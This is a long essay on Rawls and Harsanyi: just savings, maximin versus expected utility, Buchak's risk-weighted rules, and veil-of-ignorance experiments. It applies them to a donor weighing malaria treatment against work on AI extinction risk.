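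Rawls accepted her criticism but not an assembly of all generations, which he thought stretched the imagination too far. In his later work, people in the original position still belong to one generation, but they must choose a savings principle that they would want all earlier generations to have followed. English had also suggested this, according to Mogensen, who tries to explain why self-interested people would accept the condition. He argues that they should treat their decision as evidence of what earlier generations did. Rawls's theory assumes that every generation complies with the principles of justice, so people who choose a high rate of saving learn that their ancestors saved a lot for them. They cannot cause their ancestors to save, but they can prefer the choice that would give them better news about how much their ancestors saved.

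### A Rawlsian duty to prevent catastrophe

The just savings principle and the duty of assistance have the same purpose, which Rawls described as "to realize and preserve just (or decent) institutions". An existential catastrophe would destroy such institutions everywhere, often permanently. It seems odd to require a generation to maintain its courts and schools but not to protect them from an event that would end them all. Rawls gave the survival of just institutions great weight. He condemned attacks on civilians in war, yet thought Britain's bombing of German cities was arguably justifiable while Britain stood alone, because a Nazi victory would have endangered constitutional democracy and civilized life.

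This argument works best for a permanent tyranny or a collapse without recovery. Later people would live through these outcomes and lack just institutions because of what an earlier generation did. Anyone who might belong to a later generation would want earlier generations to have prevented these outcomes.

Extinction is a harder case, because it leaves no later people who would lack just institutions. Mogensen notes that people in the original position know they exist whatever principle they choose. They therefore gain nothing for themselves by wanting their ancestors to have prevented extinction, but they do have a strong interest in not dying in one. A Rawlsian duty to prevent extinction can therefore rest on the claims of the people who would die in it, whether or not they are alive now. A duty based on the lives that would never begin needs another argument. Hubin, in *Justice and Future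 Generations*, proposes that people can have duties of justice concerning future generations without owing them to those generations. Present people could, for example, owe it to one another to leave a livable world.

Climate change shows how such a duty might work in practice. Pontin argues that Rawls's revised principle makes environmental duties easier to specify because it starts from what earlier generations handed down rather than from guesses about what future people will need. In *Juliana*, young Americans sued the federal government over climate change, arguing in part that it was denying them protections that earlier generations had enjoyed. The Paris Agreement uses a similar baseline, measuring warming against the climate before industrialization.

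A similar rule for existential risk would forbid a generation to pass on a higher risk than it inherited. Earlier generations lived with asteroids and volcanoes, and recent ones with nuclear weapons, but none before the present one passed on a serious risk from advanced AI. The rule would require governments to reduce the risk from AI, and would give lower priority to reducing the natural risks that people have always faced. If an earlier generation had raised the risk, its successors would have to do more to make up for it, as Pontin argues for environmental damage.

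Pontin also describes a difficulty with the young plaintiffs' argument. The coal that made their climate more dangerous also helped make their country rich, and a fair comparison between generations might have to count both. AI developers could make a similar argument by citing the medicines and economic growth that AI might bring. A Rawlsian can partly answer them, because in Rawls's theory a society with just institutions has no duty to become richer, so extra wealth is a poor reason to endanger those institutions. The answer is weaker if AI would help burdened societies out of poverty, because Rawls's theory also includes a duty to help those societies.

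Even if governments accept such a rule, the donor has to choose between A and B. English would put A first, because in her version the rich save for later generations only after doing what they can for the worst-off of their own time. Rawls is less definite. Freeman reads him as putting both just savings and assistance before the difference principle, but this does not rank the two against each other. English's remark about oiling the machines gives B some support, because $10 million is a small sacrifice for the rich. But that support depends on knowing that the spending works, and B may have no effect.

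### The claim that the difference principle favors extinction

A reader commenting on the essay about English argued that the difference principle would endorse extinction, because some future people will probably have terrible lives and would never exist if humanity died out. The commenter allowed for exceptions, such as if extinction itself made some lives worse than any that would otherwise have followed, or if humanity would prevent even worse lives among animals.

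Adding numbers to a list can never raise its lowest number. Likewise, if the rule depends only on the worst life among everyone who ever lives, additional generations can lower the minimum or leave it unchanged, but they cannot raise it unless they change the lives already on the list.

The result depends on whose welfare counts. Suppose 0 stands for a life neither better nor worse than never existing. The worst-off person alive now has a lifetime welfare of 5 if humanity survives and 4 if it dies out soon. The table shows which outcome maximin prefers if the worst-off future person would have a welfare of 3 (a life worth living) or −5 (a life not worth living).

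| Whose welfare counts | Worst future life at 3 | Worst future life at −5 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who lives, now or later | Extinction | Extinction |
| Everyone who lives in either outcome, with 0 for never being born | Survival | Extinction |
| Only people alive now | Survival | Survival |

The first row is the least plausible because it ranks extinction as better even when every future life would be worth living, if just one would be slightly worse than the worst life today. The second row avoids this, but it still ranks extinction as better if a single future life would fall below zero, however many billions of people would live well.

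The result changes if the comparison includes people who have already died, because some of their lives were appalling. If 100 billion people have lived so far, and the 80 billion future people from the running example face the same range of fates, the chance that the worst life of all is still to come is 80 in 180, or 44 percent. Otherwise the worst life is already in the past, and extinction and survival tie. Under maximin, survival is better only if extinction itself would produce the worst life.

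Another participant in the discussion replied that the difference principle applies only to institutions, as Rawls intended. If it applied to every action or event, having a child who turned out to be badly off could violate it, and so could almost any other act. This reply fits Rawls's text, where he compared how the worst-off group would fare under different arrangements of a continuing society. That group would not fare better under extinction, because it would have no members. Rawls also gave basic liberties priority over the difference principle, so a government could not kill its citizens to raise the minimum.

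The drawback of this reply is that if the difference principle does not rank populations, it cannot be used to condemn extinction for preventing future lives any more than to recommend it. A donor who uses the principle for decisions about money also has to restrict it, because otherwise it would imply that preventing extinction is a mistake. The third row of the table shows the simplest restriction, which is to count only people who are alive now. This excludes the 80 billion future people, so A wins, as it did in the previous section.

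The just savings principle also does not clearly rule out a generation that peacefully decides to be the last. Mogensen discusses Gustafsson's problem, in which people in the original position consider the rule that every generation should consume everything and leave no descendants. If they choose it, they must be the first generation, and they can use up everything. Mogensen answers that this reasoning assumes their choice causes later generations to exist or not. If the choice is only evidence, then choosing to save would indicate that many generations exist and that they may belong to a rich one, which they may well prefer to learn. This gives them a reason to reject the rule, but one based on their own prospects rather than concern for later generations.

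The essay about English suggests giving future lives weight more directly by putting possible people behind the veil as well. If they prefer a good life to none, they would agree to a large future population, within the limits of the difference principle. Mogensen's objection to an assembly of all generations applies here too. The principle the participants choose affects who will ever be born, so nobody can say who belongs in the assembly until it has decided.

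## Choosing between maximin and expected utility: Rawls and Harsanyi

People behind the veil of ignorance do not know which life they will have, so they need a rule for comparing societies in which some lives go well and others badly. Rawls thought they would compare the worst life in each society, and Harsanyi thought they would compare the average. A donor choosing between malaria medicine and AI-risk work also needs a rule, and the choice matters most when a huge loss has a tiny probability.

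### Harsanyi's impartial observer

Harsanyi began by distinguishing personal preferences from moral ones. In an essay that Sen and Williams reprinted in *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), he imagined a millionaire who prefers capitalism because he is rich under it and would be a badly paid official under socialism. His preference may be reasonable, but nobody would call it a moral judgment. It would become one if he compared the two systems as though he were equally likely to end up in any position in either.

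The argument from there to utilitarianism is short. Suppose a society has *n* people, whose utilities under some social system are *U*₁, *U*₂, …, *U*ₙ. An impartial observer imagines having a probability of 1/*n* of being each of them, with that person's tastes as well as circumstances. The observer's preferences also satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory:

- She can rank any two options, and if she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, she prefers X to Z.
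- If she prefers X to Y, she still does when each comes with the same chance of getting some third option instead.
- If X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good as Y. This is the continuity axiom.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that anyone who meets these conditions chooses as if maximizing the expected value of a utility function. Since the observer gives every position the same probability, her expected utility is

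(*U*₁ + *U*₂ + … + *U*ₙ) / *n*,

which is the average utility of the society. If one system gives two people utilities of 10 and 2 and another gives both of them 5, she chooses the first, with an average of 6. Maximin selects the second.

In *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, Harsanyi (1955) also proved an aggregation theorem that needs no veil of ignorance. It assumes that each person's preferences and society's preferences satisfy the axioms, and that society is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are. It follows that society's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities, *a*₁*U*₁ + *a*₂*U*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*U*ₙ, plus a constant.

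The proof considers what happens when chance decides between options. Society is indifferent between two options whenever everyone in it is, so an option's social value can depend only on each person's expected utility. If a coin toss decides between two options, each person's expected utility is halfway between its values under the two options, and the axioms imply that society's is too. The same reasoning applies to any other odds, and only a weighted sum fits this pattern. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, which the online essay *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism* compares to an election in which some people's votes count more than others'. Harsanyi used the observer's equal chance of being each person to make the weights equal.

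The main objection to both arguments is that the utilities need not measure welfare. According to Daskal's *Original Position Models, Trade-offs and Continuity* (2015), Amartya Sen raised this objection in 1976 and John Weymark later developed it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities describe how a person chooses between gambles, which may not match how well off she is. Suppose two people are cautious about their welfare *w*, so they choose gambles that maximize the expected value of √*w*. One society gives them welfare of 100 and 4, and another gives them 49 each. Total welfare is higher in the first society, 104 against 98. But Harsanyi's formula adds the square roots, and their sum is higher in the second, 14 against 12. He has shown that society should maximize a sum of utilities, but that sum may not be total welfare.

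In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, Harsanyi answered a similar objection from Rawls by arguing that these utilities show how much people care about different things. On his account, a man who pays $5 for a 1-in-1,000 chance of winning $1,000 must value the $1,000 at least 1,000 times as much as the $5. But the man may just enjoy gambling, or give small chances more weight than their probability. The ticket price shows how much he values the prize only if he judges gambles by their expected value, and Sen's objection is that people may not.

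### Rawls's case for maximin

Rawls did not consider maximin a good rule for most decisions. He thought the original position was a special case because it meets three conditions, which *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (Buchak 2017) sets out in its discussion of Rawls's and Harsanyi's theories.

- The parties have no basis for assigning probabilities to the positions they might occupy.
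- They care little about what they might gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees them.
- The other options could leave them far below that minimum, in a situation they could not accept.

Rawls argued that utilitarianism could justify serious restrictions of liberty, or even slavery, if other people gained enough. His principles rule this out. Someone who might turn out to be a slave, and who cannot tell how likely that is, has a strong reason to choose those principles.

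The conditions support the difference principle much less strongly. Rawls also compared his theory with a mixed view that protects the same basic liberties but distributes income by another rule, such as average utility. Nobody can end up a slave under either theory, and Buchak notes that Rawls here stressed the second condition, that people care little about gains above the minimum. This is doubtful for income, since most people in rich countries already have much more than they need and still want more.

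Rawls also argued from what he called the strains of commitment. Each party must be able to keep the agreement, whoever he turns out to be. Utilitarianism can require the worst-off to accept poorer prospects for their whole lives because other people gain more, and Rawls thought this was too much to expect, given human psychology. The better-off also give something up under the difference principle, but he thought they could accept the loss more easily, because they remain better off and depend on everyone else's cooperation for what they have.

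Rawls also thought that a choice based on maximin would be easier to justify to other people, including the chooser's own descendants, than one based on equal probabilities. Harsanyi thought the opposite. If the original position had been a historical event, he wrote, anyone except the worst-off person could complain about an ancestor who had voted to give that person undue priority. The person complaining might have missed out on a life-saving drug or a university education because of that vote.

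The two also disagreed about probability. Rawls granted that if the parties used probabilities, equal ones would be reasonable, but he objected to probabilities that rest on no evidence. Harsanyi replied that nobody can avoid using probabilities. Someone who chooses to receive $100 if a candidate wins an election, rather than $100 if the candidate loses, is treating a win as at least 50 percent likely. In the same way, he argued, people who follow maximin act as if the worst outcome were almost certain.

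That last step does not always hold. Suppose one bet pays $10 on heads, another pays $10 on tails, and a third option pays $1 for certain. Maximin selects the certain dollar. But one of the two bets has an expected value of at least $5 whatever the probability of heads, so an expected-value maximizer would never choose the dollar. The worst outcome is tails for the first bet and heads for the second, and these cannot both be almost certain.

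Peres (2021), in *The Harsanyi-Rawls Debate*, connects the two positions with older rules for choosing in ignorance. Harsanyi's assumption of equal chances follows Laplace's principle of treating possibilities as equally likely when there is no reason to favor any of them, while maximin comes from the statistician Abraham Wald. Peres prefers maximin because people with little information can more easily agree on a simple rule.

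### Harsanyi's counterexamples

In Harsanyi's most famous counterexample to maximin, a New Yorker must choose between a tedious, badly paid job at home and a much better one in Chicago, which she can take only by flying there the next day. The worst outcome of staying is a poor job, and the worst outcome of going is death in a plane crash, so maximin requires her to stay however safe the flight is. Harsanyi added that a person who took maximin seriously could never cross a street or get married. If death has a value of 0, the New York job 40 and the Chicago job 100, she maximizes expected utility by flying unless the probability of a crash is above 60 percent.

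Rawls did not have to defend staying in New York, because the flight does not meet his conditions. Airlines have long safety records, so the passenger can estimate the risk, and she cares a great deal about the better job. Some real catastrophes may fit the conditions better. In reply, Harsanyi granted that maximin gives sensible results in the situations Rawls described, but only because expected utility gives nearly the same results there. Where the two rules clearly differ, he thought expected utility was always the reasonable one.

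In another example, a society that has met everyone's material needs has just enough money left either to teach higher mathematics to a gifted person who longs to learn it or to give special training to a person with a severe intellectual disability, who might learn to tie his shoelaces. Under the difference principle, the money goes to the second person because he is worse off, however little he gains. Rawls believed that priorities like this follow from Kant's principle that people should never treat one another merely as means. Harsanyi found this derivation forced. He argued that denying someone a resource that was never his does not treat him as a means, and that if it did, putting his trivial need before another person's important one would treat that person as a means even more.

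Rawls limited his principle to institutions. He also warned that a counterexample may show only that a theory is wrong somewhere, when the important question is which theory is the best approximation overall. Harsanyi agreed where counterexamples concern minor details, but he thought his own counted against Rawls's basic principle.

Daskal traces the dispute to the continuity axiom. Together with the other axioms, it implies that even an ordinary benefit justifies a small enough risk of any disaster. A Rawlsian could deny this for the loss of basic liberties. Harsanyi's example of crossing a street suggests that people make no such exception even for death. Daskal concludes that rejecting continuity might support part of Rawls's principle of liberty but cannot support the difference principle. A donor who rejected continuity for extinction would value any reduction in its probability above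 any number of children's lives, and would choose B, the AI-risk work, as long as it had some chance of working.

Chung (2022), in *When utilitarianism dominates justice as fairness*, presents an economic model in which everyone, even the worst-off, has higher overall well-being under utilitarianism than under Rawls's principles if people's productive abilities differ enough. This is possible because the difference principle maximizes the worst-off group's share of goods such as income, which are only part of well-being. The parties could then choose utilitarianism without deciding how to treat risk, so they would need neither maximin nor expected utility. The donor does have to decide how to treat risk, because A, the malaria program, does more good in some states of the world and B does more in others.

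The dispute between Rawls and Harsanyi may also have no winner. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls–Harsanyi Dispute*, argues that they reached different conclusions because they were modelling different moral ideals, and not, as many commentators think, because Rawls applied decision theory badly and Harsanyi corrected him. Harsanyi's observer gives everyone's interests the same weight by imagining that she has an equal chance of being any of them. Rawls's parties want terms that each person could accept for the one life he will actually have. Harsanyi's own text gives this reading some support, since he said the equal chances could express a purely moral principle of giving everyone's interests the same weight. If Moehler is right, a donor who prefers one rule has to defend it on moral grounds, and neither logic nor laboratory results about what people choose can replace that defence.

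### Risk-weighted expected utility

Buchak developed a rule that lies between expected utility and maximin. In one of her examples, a trip to the beach is worth 2 if the weather is cold, 3 if it is warm and 6 if it is hot. The probabilities are 20, 40 and 40 percent, so the expected utility is 0.2 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 + 0.4 × 6 = 4.

The same total can be built up from the worst outcome. The trip is certain to be worth at least 2. There is an 80 percent chance that it will be worth 1 more than that, and a 40 percent chance of a further 3:

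2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 4.

Someone who cares more about how things go in bad weather can give the gains above the minimum less weight than their probability. Buchak represents this with a risk function, *r*. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², an 80 percent chance has a weight of 0.64 and a 40 percent chance has a weight of 0.16, and the trip is worth

2 + 0.64 × 1 + 0.16 × 3 = 3.12.

This person would give up the trip for any certain alternative worth more than 3.12, while someone who maximizes expected utility would require one worth more than 4. Both agree that the chance of a hot day is 40 percent, but she gives the benefit of a hot day less weight in her decision.

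In general, let *u*₁, *u*₂, …, *u*ₙ be the possible outcomes from worst to best, and let *P*ᵢ be the probability of getting at least *u*ᵢ. Risk-weighted expected utility is

*u*₁ + *r*(*P*₂)(*u*₂ − *u*₁) + … + *r*(*P*ₙ)(*u*ₙ − *u*ₙ₋₁).

If *r*(*p*) = *p*, this is ordinary expected utility. If *r*(*p*) is zero for every probability below 1, only *u*₁ is left, which is maximin. Buchak thinks a wide range of attitudes between these two are reasonable.

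### Caution behind the veil

Buchak uses this rule to revive the argument from the veil of ignorance. Like Harsanyi, she assumes that the parties have an equal chance of being anyone and agree on how good each life would be. But people differ in how much risk they accept, so she has to decide which attitude to risk the parties should have.

Buchak bases her answer on how we should choose for people whose attitudes to risk we do not know. An acquaintance might have a painful shoulder, caused by either a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would greatly relieve a spasm but would make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would do nothing for a spasm and would slightly ease a pulled muscle. The acquaintance could reasonably choose heat for himself. But Buchak thinks a helper who does not know his attitude to risk should apply ice, unless a pulled muscle is very unlikely. In her view, the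 helper should choose as if the acquaintance had the most cautious attitude to risk that is still reasonable.

Parties who follow this principle rank societies by the same formula, with people in place of outcomes. Everyone's interests count, but those of the worse-off count more. Buchak calls this view relative prioritarianism. In her main example, one policy gives 20 percent of people a utility of 1, 50 percent 4, 29 percent 6 and 1 percent 7. Another policy gives everyone 4. The first has a slightly higher average, 4.01, but with *r*(*p*) = *p*² its weighted average is only 3.1, so relative prioritarianism favors the second policy, as maximin does. If the second policy instead gave everyone 1.1, maximin would still favor it, because the worst-off get only 1 under the first policy, but relative prioritarianism would favor the first.

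Buchak supports this middle position by considering what a government could say to the people who lose out under a policy. The government owes all of them a justification, and it owes the worse-off a stronger one. The well-off can accept a loss of 20 units that gives the worse-off 10. They may find it hard to accept a loss of 2,000 for the same 10, though maximin would require that too.

Buchak's argument depends heavily on the rule about strangers. Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, agrees that choosing for others differs from choosing for oneself, but concludes that people should reject risk aversion and maximize expected welfare when they choose for others. Buchak's shoulder example is persuasive for one patient, but less so for a policy that affects millions, where a cautious choice can mean that many more people suffer. She also admits that nobody can draw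 a precise line between reasonable and unreasonable caution, so her argument does not settle how much extra weight the worse-off should get.

Stefánsson (2019), in *Ambiguity Aversion behind the Veil of Ignorance*, assumes that the parties face ambiguity. They think that several different sets of probabilities could be the true one, so they cannot settle on one probability for each position. Harsanyi and Buchak give the parties exact probabilities, while Rawls gives them none.

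Many people dislike ambiguity. For example, if they win $10 when a coin lands heads, they would rather bet on a coin they know is fair than on one that has either two heads or two tails, even though they think heads is equally likely with either coin. Stefánsson argues that this is a form of risk aversion. The fair coin's chance of heads is one half, while the other coin's is either 0 or 1, so betting on the second coin means gambling on what its chance of heads is. If the parties must be as cautious as is reasonable, they should therefore also avoid ambiguity.

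Stefánsson concludes that such parties would choose a kind of egalitarianism, in which the value of a life depends partly on how other people fare. One of his examples has two groups of equal size. Considered apart from how others fare, a life in the first group has a value of 9 and a life in the second has a value of 4. In a society that contains both groups, these lives contribute 3 and 2, so the society is worth 2.5. In standard utilitarianism, a life's contribution would not depend on how others fared. He suggests that the veil of ignorance may be unable to settle such debates, because small changes in how philosophers model the parties lead to different theories.

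### What the rules imply for options A and B

The table applies the rules to the donor's choice and gives the results in years of life gained compared with doing nothing. It assumes a 3 percent risk that humanity dies out ten years after the gift, and that B lowers this risk by 1 in 2 million, the midpoint of B's range. It counts only people now alive. The third row assumes that the children in A are the worst-off people and that everyone gains equally from B.

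| Rule | Gain from A | Gain from B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 117,000 | 160,000 | B |
| Risk-weighted expected utility, with *r*(*p*) = *p*² | 114,000 | 310,000 | B |
| Relative prioritarianism, with the same weights for people | 234,000 | 160,000 | A |
| Outcome maximin | 20,000 | 0 | A |

The second and third rows use the same function but lead to opposite verdicts. Caution about outcomes nearly doubles the value of B, because B makes the worst outcome less likely. Priority for worse-off people doubles the value of A, because the children are at the bottom of the ranking, where a benefit has twice the average weight. Under relative prioritarianism, B would have to lower the risk by about 0.73 in a million to match A.

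Although maximin is the limit of increasing caution, it reverses the verdict in the second row. Replacing *p*² with a higher power of *p* at first increases B's lead. A overtakes B only when the exponent passes 250, where a 97 percent chance of survival has a weight below 1/2000. No reasonable attitude to risk is nearly that cautious. If extinction is the worst outcome, a donor who gives bad outcomes extra weight, but not all the weight, therefore has more reason to fund B than one who maximizes expected utility.

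The gap between expected utility and maximin grows with the stakes. If 8 billion lives are at stake, B has to lower the risk by 1 in 4 million to match the 2,000 lives A saves. With 8 trillion at stake, 1 in 4 billion is enough. Expected utility multiplies the stakes by the probability, so a large enough loss can determine the choice at almost any probability. Under outcome maximin, only the worst outcome counts, so adding trillions of people to the outcome in which humanity survives changes nothing. Harsanyi complained that maximin lets a highly unlikely event decide everything. Expected utility can do much the same when the stakes are this large, though the event's influence would at least shrink if its probability fell further.

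Harsanyi's observer maximizes average utility, so his own theory does not multiply by the size of the population. He pointed out that average and total utility rank outcomes the same way when the number of people is fixed but differ on population policy, where he thought the average was far superior. If humanity survives and 80 billion more people live, total utilitarianism counts all their happiness as a gain. Under average utilitarianism, their existence is neither a gain nor a loss if their lives are as good as everyone else's, and it is a loss if their lives are good but slightly worse.

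This makes the case for preventing extinction weaker than under total utilitarianism. If the donor averages over the people now alive, B at the midpoint is worth 4,000 lives and A is worth 2,000. When future people count in full, B is worth 44,000.

Averaging over everyone who will ever live from now on is more complicated. Suppose that lives last 70 years on average and that extinction would cut this to 30 for people now alive. B then raises the expected average by 40 years divided by 2 million, or 0.00002 years, however many people come later. A's 120,000 years, divided among 88 billion people, add 0.0000014 years. B's gain is about 15 times A's, compared with 25 times for total years. Oddly, much of B's lead comes from dividing the children's gain among everyone born later, even though each child gains just as much however many people that is.

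Buchak and Stefánsson avoid this problem by assuming a fixed population. Their arguments therefore apply to the people who would die in an extinction but assign no weight to people who will exist only if humanity survives.

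## Experiments on choices behind a veil of ignorance and in charitable giving

Rawls and Harsanyi both relied on argument alone to predict what people behind a veil of ignorance would choose. Since the 1980s, researchers have offered volunteers similar choices with small sums of money at stake. Others have studied how donors choose between a charity that offers a nearly certain benefit and one that might help prevent a catastrophe.

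### Groups that chose how to divide income

Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey (1987), in *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice*, tested two predictions they found in Rawls: that people behind a veil would agree unanimously on a principle, and that they would pick the difference principle. Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992), in *Choosing Justice*, describe 98 experiments of this kind with students in Manitoba, Maryland, Florida and Warsaw. Groups of five considered four rules for choosing an income distribution:

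- Maximize the lowest income.
- Maximize the average income.
- Maximize the average among distributions that guarantee everyone a minimum, or floor, which the group sets.
- Maximize the average among distributions that keep the gap between richest and poorest below a limit, which the group sets.

Participants first practiced on the yearly household incomes below. The averages assume that the five classes are the same size.

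| Distribution | Lowest class | Second lowest | Middle | Second highest | Highest class | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $12,000 | $13,000 | $24,000 | $27,000 | $32,000 | $21,600 |
| 2 | $13,000 | $17,000 | $20,000 | $22,000 | $28,000 | $20,000 |
| 3 | $14,000 | $16,000 | $21,000 | $24,000 | $31,000 | $21,200 |
| 4 | $15,000 | $16,000 | $19,000 | $20,000 | $21,000 | $18,200 |

Each rule can select a different distribution. Maximizing the minimum selects distribution 4, and maximizing the average selects distribution 1. Maximizing the average with a floor of $14,000 selects distribution 3, because only 3 and 4 meet the floor and 3 has the higher average. If the constraint is instead a maximum gap of $15,000, only 2 and 4 qualify, and the rule selects 2 for its higher average.

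In the basic design, participants then applied the rules on their own and drew slips that gave them an income class and $1 for every $10,000 of income. After that, the group discussed which rule to adopt for a round with higher stakes, without knowing which distributions the experimenters had prepared. If a secret ballot was unanimous, the experimenters picked a distribution that fitted the rule and gave each member a random place in it. If the group could not agree, they picked any distribution at random. In some versions the members earned their income, but they learned what the work was only after the group had a rule, so nobody could tell who would be good at it. (They had to correct spelling mistakes in the dense prose of the sociologist Talcott Parsons.)

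Of the 81 groups that chose a rule, one chose to maximize the lowest income and ten chose to maximize the average. About three in four chose to maximize the average while guaranteeing a minimum income, or floor. Seven groups failed to reach the required unanimous agreement. All seven were in Warsaw, where the Polish researchers who replicated the experiment called a vote after five minutes. The floor rule was also the most popular in Warsaw, but the average floor there was $19,733, compared with $10,269 to $11,272 at the three North American universities.

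In their discussions, most groups wanted nobody to go without basic necessities, but they worried that a high floor would weaken the incentive to work. One participant hoped to be rich and added, "I don't want the feeling that there are people hungry." Frohlich and Oppenheimer quote the philosopher R. M. Hare, who objected in 1973 that Rawls's arguments for maximin support insurance against calamity instead. People insure their houses against fire, but they do not spend everything they have to make the worst outcome as good as possible. Rawls granted in 1995 that a principle with a guaranteed minimum was a reasonable alternative to his own, in a passage that the blog Darwinian Conservatism (2014) quotes.

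One group in 81 is very little support for the difference principle, but the test was not entirely fair to it. The instructions told participants that under this rule nobody's income could rise unless the poorest people's income rose too. Rawls's lexical version allows such gains as long as the poorest lose nothing. The stakes were also small. Rawls recommended maximin for choices that could end in a situation nobody could accept, but in the practice round the worst places in distributions 1 and 4 paid $1.20 and $1.50, a difference of only 30 cents. Frohlich and Oppenheimer tried to make losses feel more serious, for example by giving some groups a $40 credit and asking them to choose a rule for dividing reductions in it, but they acknowledge that no wording could turn such payments into lifetime incomes.

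The experiment did not test Harsanyi's view fairly either. He wanted to maximize average utility, but the only average the groups could vote to maximize was average income. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's utility, distribution 3 has the highest average utility in the table, although distribution 1 has the highest average income. A follower of Harsanyi could therefore have voted for a floor of $14,000.

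The available distributions also affect how far the floor rule departs from maximizing the average. A floor of $11,000, about what the North American groups chose, would exclude nothing in the table, so the rule would select distribution 1. In another practice situation, maximizing the average left the lowest class with $6,000, so the same floor would have made a large difference.

Frohlich and Oppenheimer believe experiments like these can help discover what is fair, because people who do not know their own place have a reason to be impartial. But a group that needs a unanimous vote also has a reason to settle on something in the middle. The results are good evidence that many people will accept an income floor as a compromise, which is useful to know when designing institutions, but they do not settle whether it is the right rule.

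### Imagining an equal chance of being anyone

Other experiments seem to favor Harsanyi. *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2019) reports seven experiments with a total of 6,261 participants. *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias* (Huang, Bernhard and colleagues, 2021) explains the method. Some participants first imagine that they are equally likely to be any of the people a decision affects, and say what they would want for purely selfish reasons. They then make a moral judgment about the original case. A control group judges the same case without doing the exercise.

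In one case, the only way to save five people from a runaway trolley is to push another person off a footbridge into its path. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the six has a 5 in 6 chance of living with the push and a 1 in 6 chance without it. Participants who had thought about these odds were more likely to approve of pushing. *How to trick your mind into making fair decisions* (Suttie, 2019) describes a similar result for a case where a hospital could take one patient off oxygen to save nine earthquake victims.

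The researchers also asked American participants to choose between sending a real $200 donation to a charity in India, where it would cure two people of blindness, and sending it to an American charity, where it would cure one. They carried out the choice of one participant picked at random. Marketplace's *want to be fair try ignorance* (2020) reports that participants in the veil group, who imagined a two-in-three chance of being one of the two people in India, were more likely to choose the Indian charity.

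To test whether the veil-of-ignorance exercise worked only by making people think about numbers, the team gave 735 participants a case in which a self-driving car can save nine pedestrians by killing its passenger. One group imagined having a 1 in 10 chance of being the passenger. The other did the same arithmetic with a 9 in 10 chance, which gives the passenger far more weight than the pedestrians. The first group made more utilitarian judgments afterwards, so impartiality seems to matter, not just arithmetic.

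These results do not show that people prefer expected utility to maximin, because the two rules hardly conflict in these cases. Whatever the participants choose, somebody dies or stays blind, so the worst-off person does equally badly and maximin ranks the options equally. Leximin breaks the tie in favor of helping the larger number, which Harsanyi's rule also favors. The 2021 paper has a similar problem. In its experiments, 414 people, and then 1,276 more, were asked whether the last ventilator should go to a 65-year-old who arrived first or to a 25-year-old, either of whom would live to 80 if saved. Giving it to the younger patient saves more years of life. It also raises the lowest age at death from 25 to 65, so maximin applied to whole lives favors the younger patient too. The experiments did show that the veil reduces self-serving bias. Older participants mostly opposed favoring the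 young, and the exercise reversed this.

*Moral Decision Making* also reports an objection by Martin and colleagues that even odds make the decision one of known risk rather than ambiguity. This fits Harsanyi's theory, which assumes equal probabilities, but not Rawls's, in which the parties don't know the probabilities. People's judgments about trolley problems may be a poor guide to their views on charity. *‘Utilitarian’ judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern* found that participants who were more willing to sacrifice one person for many were not more impartial about helping others when it meant giving something up themselves. The $200 donation is better evidence about giving, though the money was not the participants' own.

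For a donor choosing between malaria medicine (A) and AI-risk work (B), the exercise repeats the expected-utility calculation. At the midpoint of its range, B lowers a random person's risk of death twice as much as A does, so a selfish person behind the veil would choose B. The exercise does not show whether the midpoint is right. Because extinction kills everyone, not knowing who one will be makes no difference to how bad it is. The participants in these experiments considered only cases in which somebody survived.

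### Principles for an AI assistant

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, found that the veil moved people toward helping the worst-off. They recruited 2,508 people for five online studies and analyzed the answers of 2,101 who understood the instructions. Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees for a bonus. Some fields had many trees and others few. Participants chose whether an AI assistant, which would also harvest trees, should help the most disadvantaged players or collect as many trees as possible by helping players who already had good fields. Participants behind the veil chose before learning which field was theirs, while the control group already knew.

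| Study | People recruited | Design | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Written description of the game | 9.3 (2.7 to 37.6) |
| 2 | 890 | Same as study 1, with more people | 2.6 (1.5 to 4.5) |
| 3 | 891 | Playable game | 2.2 (1.2 to 4.0) |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew that the other players were bots | 4.5 (1.4 to 16.8) |
| 5 | 235 | Principles had only the labels "A" and "B" | No significant effect |

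The odds ratio compares the odds of choosing to help the disadvantaged with and without the veil. If half of the control group made that choice, an odds ratio of 2.6 would mean that 72 percent did so behind the veil. The estimates from the two large studies are more reliable and much lower than the first.

After the game, the researchers gave each participant a new field and asked them to choose again. Some people had chosen to help the disadvantaged and benefited from it, but would now do better under the other principle. In study 2, 66 percent of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept their principle, compared with 30 percent in the control group.

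In study 1, whether participants mentioned fairness or equality when explaining their choice accounted for 51 percent of the variation in choices behind the veil, while their attitude to risk accounted for 6.5 percent. They gave these explanations after choosing, so some may have been justifying a choice they had made for another reason. But Weidinger and colleagues cite an experiment by Schildberg-Hörisch, whose participants gave the worst-off more priority when the decision affected other people than when it affected only themselves. Caution about their own prospects would not explain that difference.

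These results differ from Huang's mainly because the studies asked different questions. Huang's team told participants to be selfish, gave them exact odds, and used cases in which the larger group stood to lose as much per person as the smaller one. Weidinger's team gave no such instruction and made participants choose between helping players who were behind and getting a larger total harvest by helping those already ahead. Wording may also matter. The effect was not significant in study 5, where participants saw charts but no description of the principles, though a study of only 235 people could have missed a modest effect.

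Weidinger's results do not contradict the preference for an income floor either, because participants had only two principles to choose from and could not choose to guarantee a minimum and then maximize the total. Weidinger and colleagues suggest testing such mixed principles. They say that such evidence can inform the debate about which principles AI should follow but cannot settle it.

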